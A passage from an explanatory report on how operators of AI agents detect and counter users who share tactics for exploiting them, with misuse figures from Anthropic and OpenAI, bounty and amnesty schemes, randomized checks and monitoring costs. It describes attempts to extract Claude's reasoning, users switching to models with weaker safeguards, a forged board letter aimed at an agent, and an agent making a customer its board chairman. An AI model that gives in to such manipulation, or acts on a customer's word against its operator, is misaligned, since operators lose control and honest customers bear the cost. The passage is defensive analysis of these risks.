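By September, Anthropic was trying to trace accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, but this did not always end the activity. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that after the company banned nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. Employees of another company, Zhipu, switched from Anthropic's best-protected public model to an older one and a competitor's because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

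One group sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the group reused the successful techniques in a larger attack. A few failed attempts from many accounts can therefore be an early sign that a tactic is about to spread, and an operator who records only successes would miss it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a group of scammers in Cambodia. All these reports come from the companies that did the banning, so they cover only cases the companies caught, and the number missed is unknown.

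Anthropic's count of banned accounts rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). These totals cover all kinds of violations, so they are weak evidence about linked groups.

Some bans are mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of the number of appeals. The share of all bans that were mistaken could be higher, because some honest users never appeal, or lower, because most people with throwaway accounts don't appeal either.

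An office operator can't ban half a department, and usually shouldn't. It is better to change the rule for everyone at once. If the operator corrects one customer's refund and leaves the rest for later, that customer may tell colleagues to use the tactic while it still works.

### Users who help the operator

Other users hear about a tactic first. Peng and colleagues suggest rewarding people who report a weakness. They expect monitoring to work best if most people who find a weakness mean well and use the same methods as those who mean harm. Office staff who play with an agent for fun probably meet these conditions better than a fraud ring does.

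Rewarding people who report a tactic can cost the shop less than responding late. If somebody reports the $20 tactic on the first day and receives $50, the shop pays $70 in total instead of losing $620 by the fifth day. But a person who secretly used the tactic every day for three weeks would gain $420, so a $50 reward will mainly attract people who did not want to exploit it for long.

Rewards can also encourage the exploitation they are meant to prevent, because a customer could talk the agent into a ridiculous new offer just to report it. The operator can reduce this by paying only the first person to report each weakness, and only after reproducing it on a test copy. The operator should also keep reports private until the weakness is fixed. Anthropic describes an extortionist who searched published security reports for information on targets and claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000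 and $5,000 from two companies while also extorting them.

People who have used a tactic have good reason to keep quiet if reporting it means repaying the money. An amnesty could let them keep small gains if they come forward before the operator finds out. The limit on what they can keep needs to be low, or people would take as much as possible before confessing. No study appears to have tested rewards or amnesties with a shop agent's regular customers.

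Customers have helped without any reward, for example by reminding Andon Labs' agents of their profit goal. In the alert about the happy hour, the agent mentioned a warning from Craig, whom it called a trusted advisor.

An agent that takes good advice from customers can also take bad advice. One of these agents, for example, made a trusted customer chairman of its board. A button that sends a message directly to the operator would be safer than telling the agent, provided somebody reads the messages. EVE Online's developer had reports of the reactor flaw in 2005 but failed to recognise what they meant.

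### Making a copied tactic less reliable

If an agent behaved a little differently each time, a tactic that worked for one customer might fail for the next. Suppose everyone who succeeds tells three colleagues, and each colleague tries the tactic once. If it works 80% of the time, each success leads to 2.4 more on average, and the tactic spreads. If variation reduces the success rate to 20%, each success leads to only 0.6 more on average, and the tactic dies out.

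The benefit disappears if people keep trying. If each colleague makes three independent attempts, each has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. Each success then leads to about 1.5 more, so the tactic spreads again. An operator would also have to limit repeated requests.

Peng and colleagues mention defences that give the model several slightly altered versions of a message and combine its answers, or that remove random words to see whether the model then refuses. These are most promising against attacks that depend on exact wording. They are less promising against something like a forged letter from the board, which would be about as convincing with a few words missing.

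Varying the outcome is also unfair to honest customers. Two people with the same stale sandwich could ask for a refund and get different answers, and nobody could explain why. Varying the outcome would also make repairs harder to test.

It seems better to vary how closely the operator checks requests. If a human examines one refund in five at random, the chance of examining at least one use of the tactic is 49% after three uses (1 − 0.8³) and 99.9% after 31. Everyone still gets the same answer to the same request, though some wait longer for it. These checks help only if the human can recognise the false story, which may require checking the fridge in person.

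### The costs of monitoring a group

To see how a tactic spreads, an operator might want to read colleagues' messages to each other as well as their messages to the agent. For a shop that sells crisps, this would be a serious intrusion for a small benefit. Even ordinary monitoring can expose sensitive information. While investigating distillation, Anthropic saw working passwords and internal documents from people who thought they were using a different company's model.

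An operator can make monitoring less intrusive by limiting it to conversations with the agent and the transactions that follow, telling users they are monitored, and hiding names until there is a specific reason to see them. The operator loses some evidence about who taught whom, but doesn't need it to block a tactic.

Friendly coordination can look like collusion, as when ten people ask for the same refund because one of them mentioned that the fridge was broken. Suppose staff exploit the agent together in 2% of weeks, and a monitor flags 95% of those weeks and 5% of the others. In 1,000 weeks, it would flag 19 of the 20 weeks with collusion and 49 of the other 980, so only 28% of its warnings would be right.

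After a warning, someone should therefore check the fridge and perhaps pause refunds before anyone accuses a colleague. For a similar reason, Azarafrooz's benchmark separately counts false alarms on innocent activity that looks suspicious. A monitor can do well on plainly harmless messages and still wrongly flag many honest people.

Users who know the operator reads the shared channel may also move to private messages. This slows the spread, because fewer people see each success, but it can delay detection by a larger factor. Suppose daily uses of a tactic in an open channel start at one and double every day. If the operator blocks it after three days, people will have used it 7 times. In private, daily uses might double only every three days, but if the operator took 15 days to notice, people would have used it 93 times.
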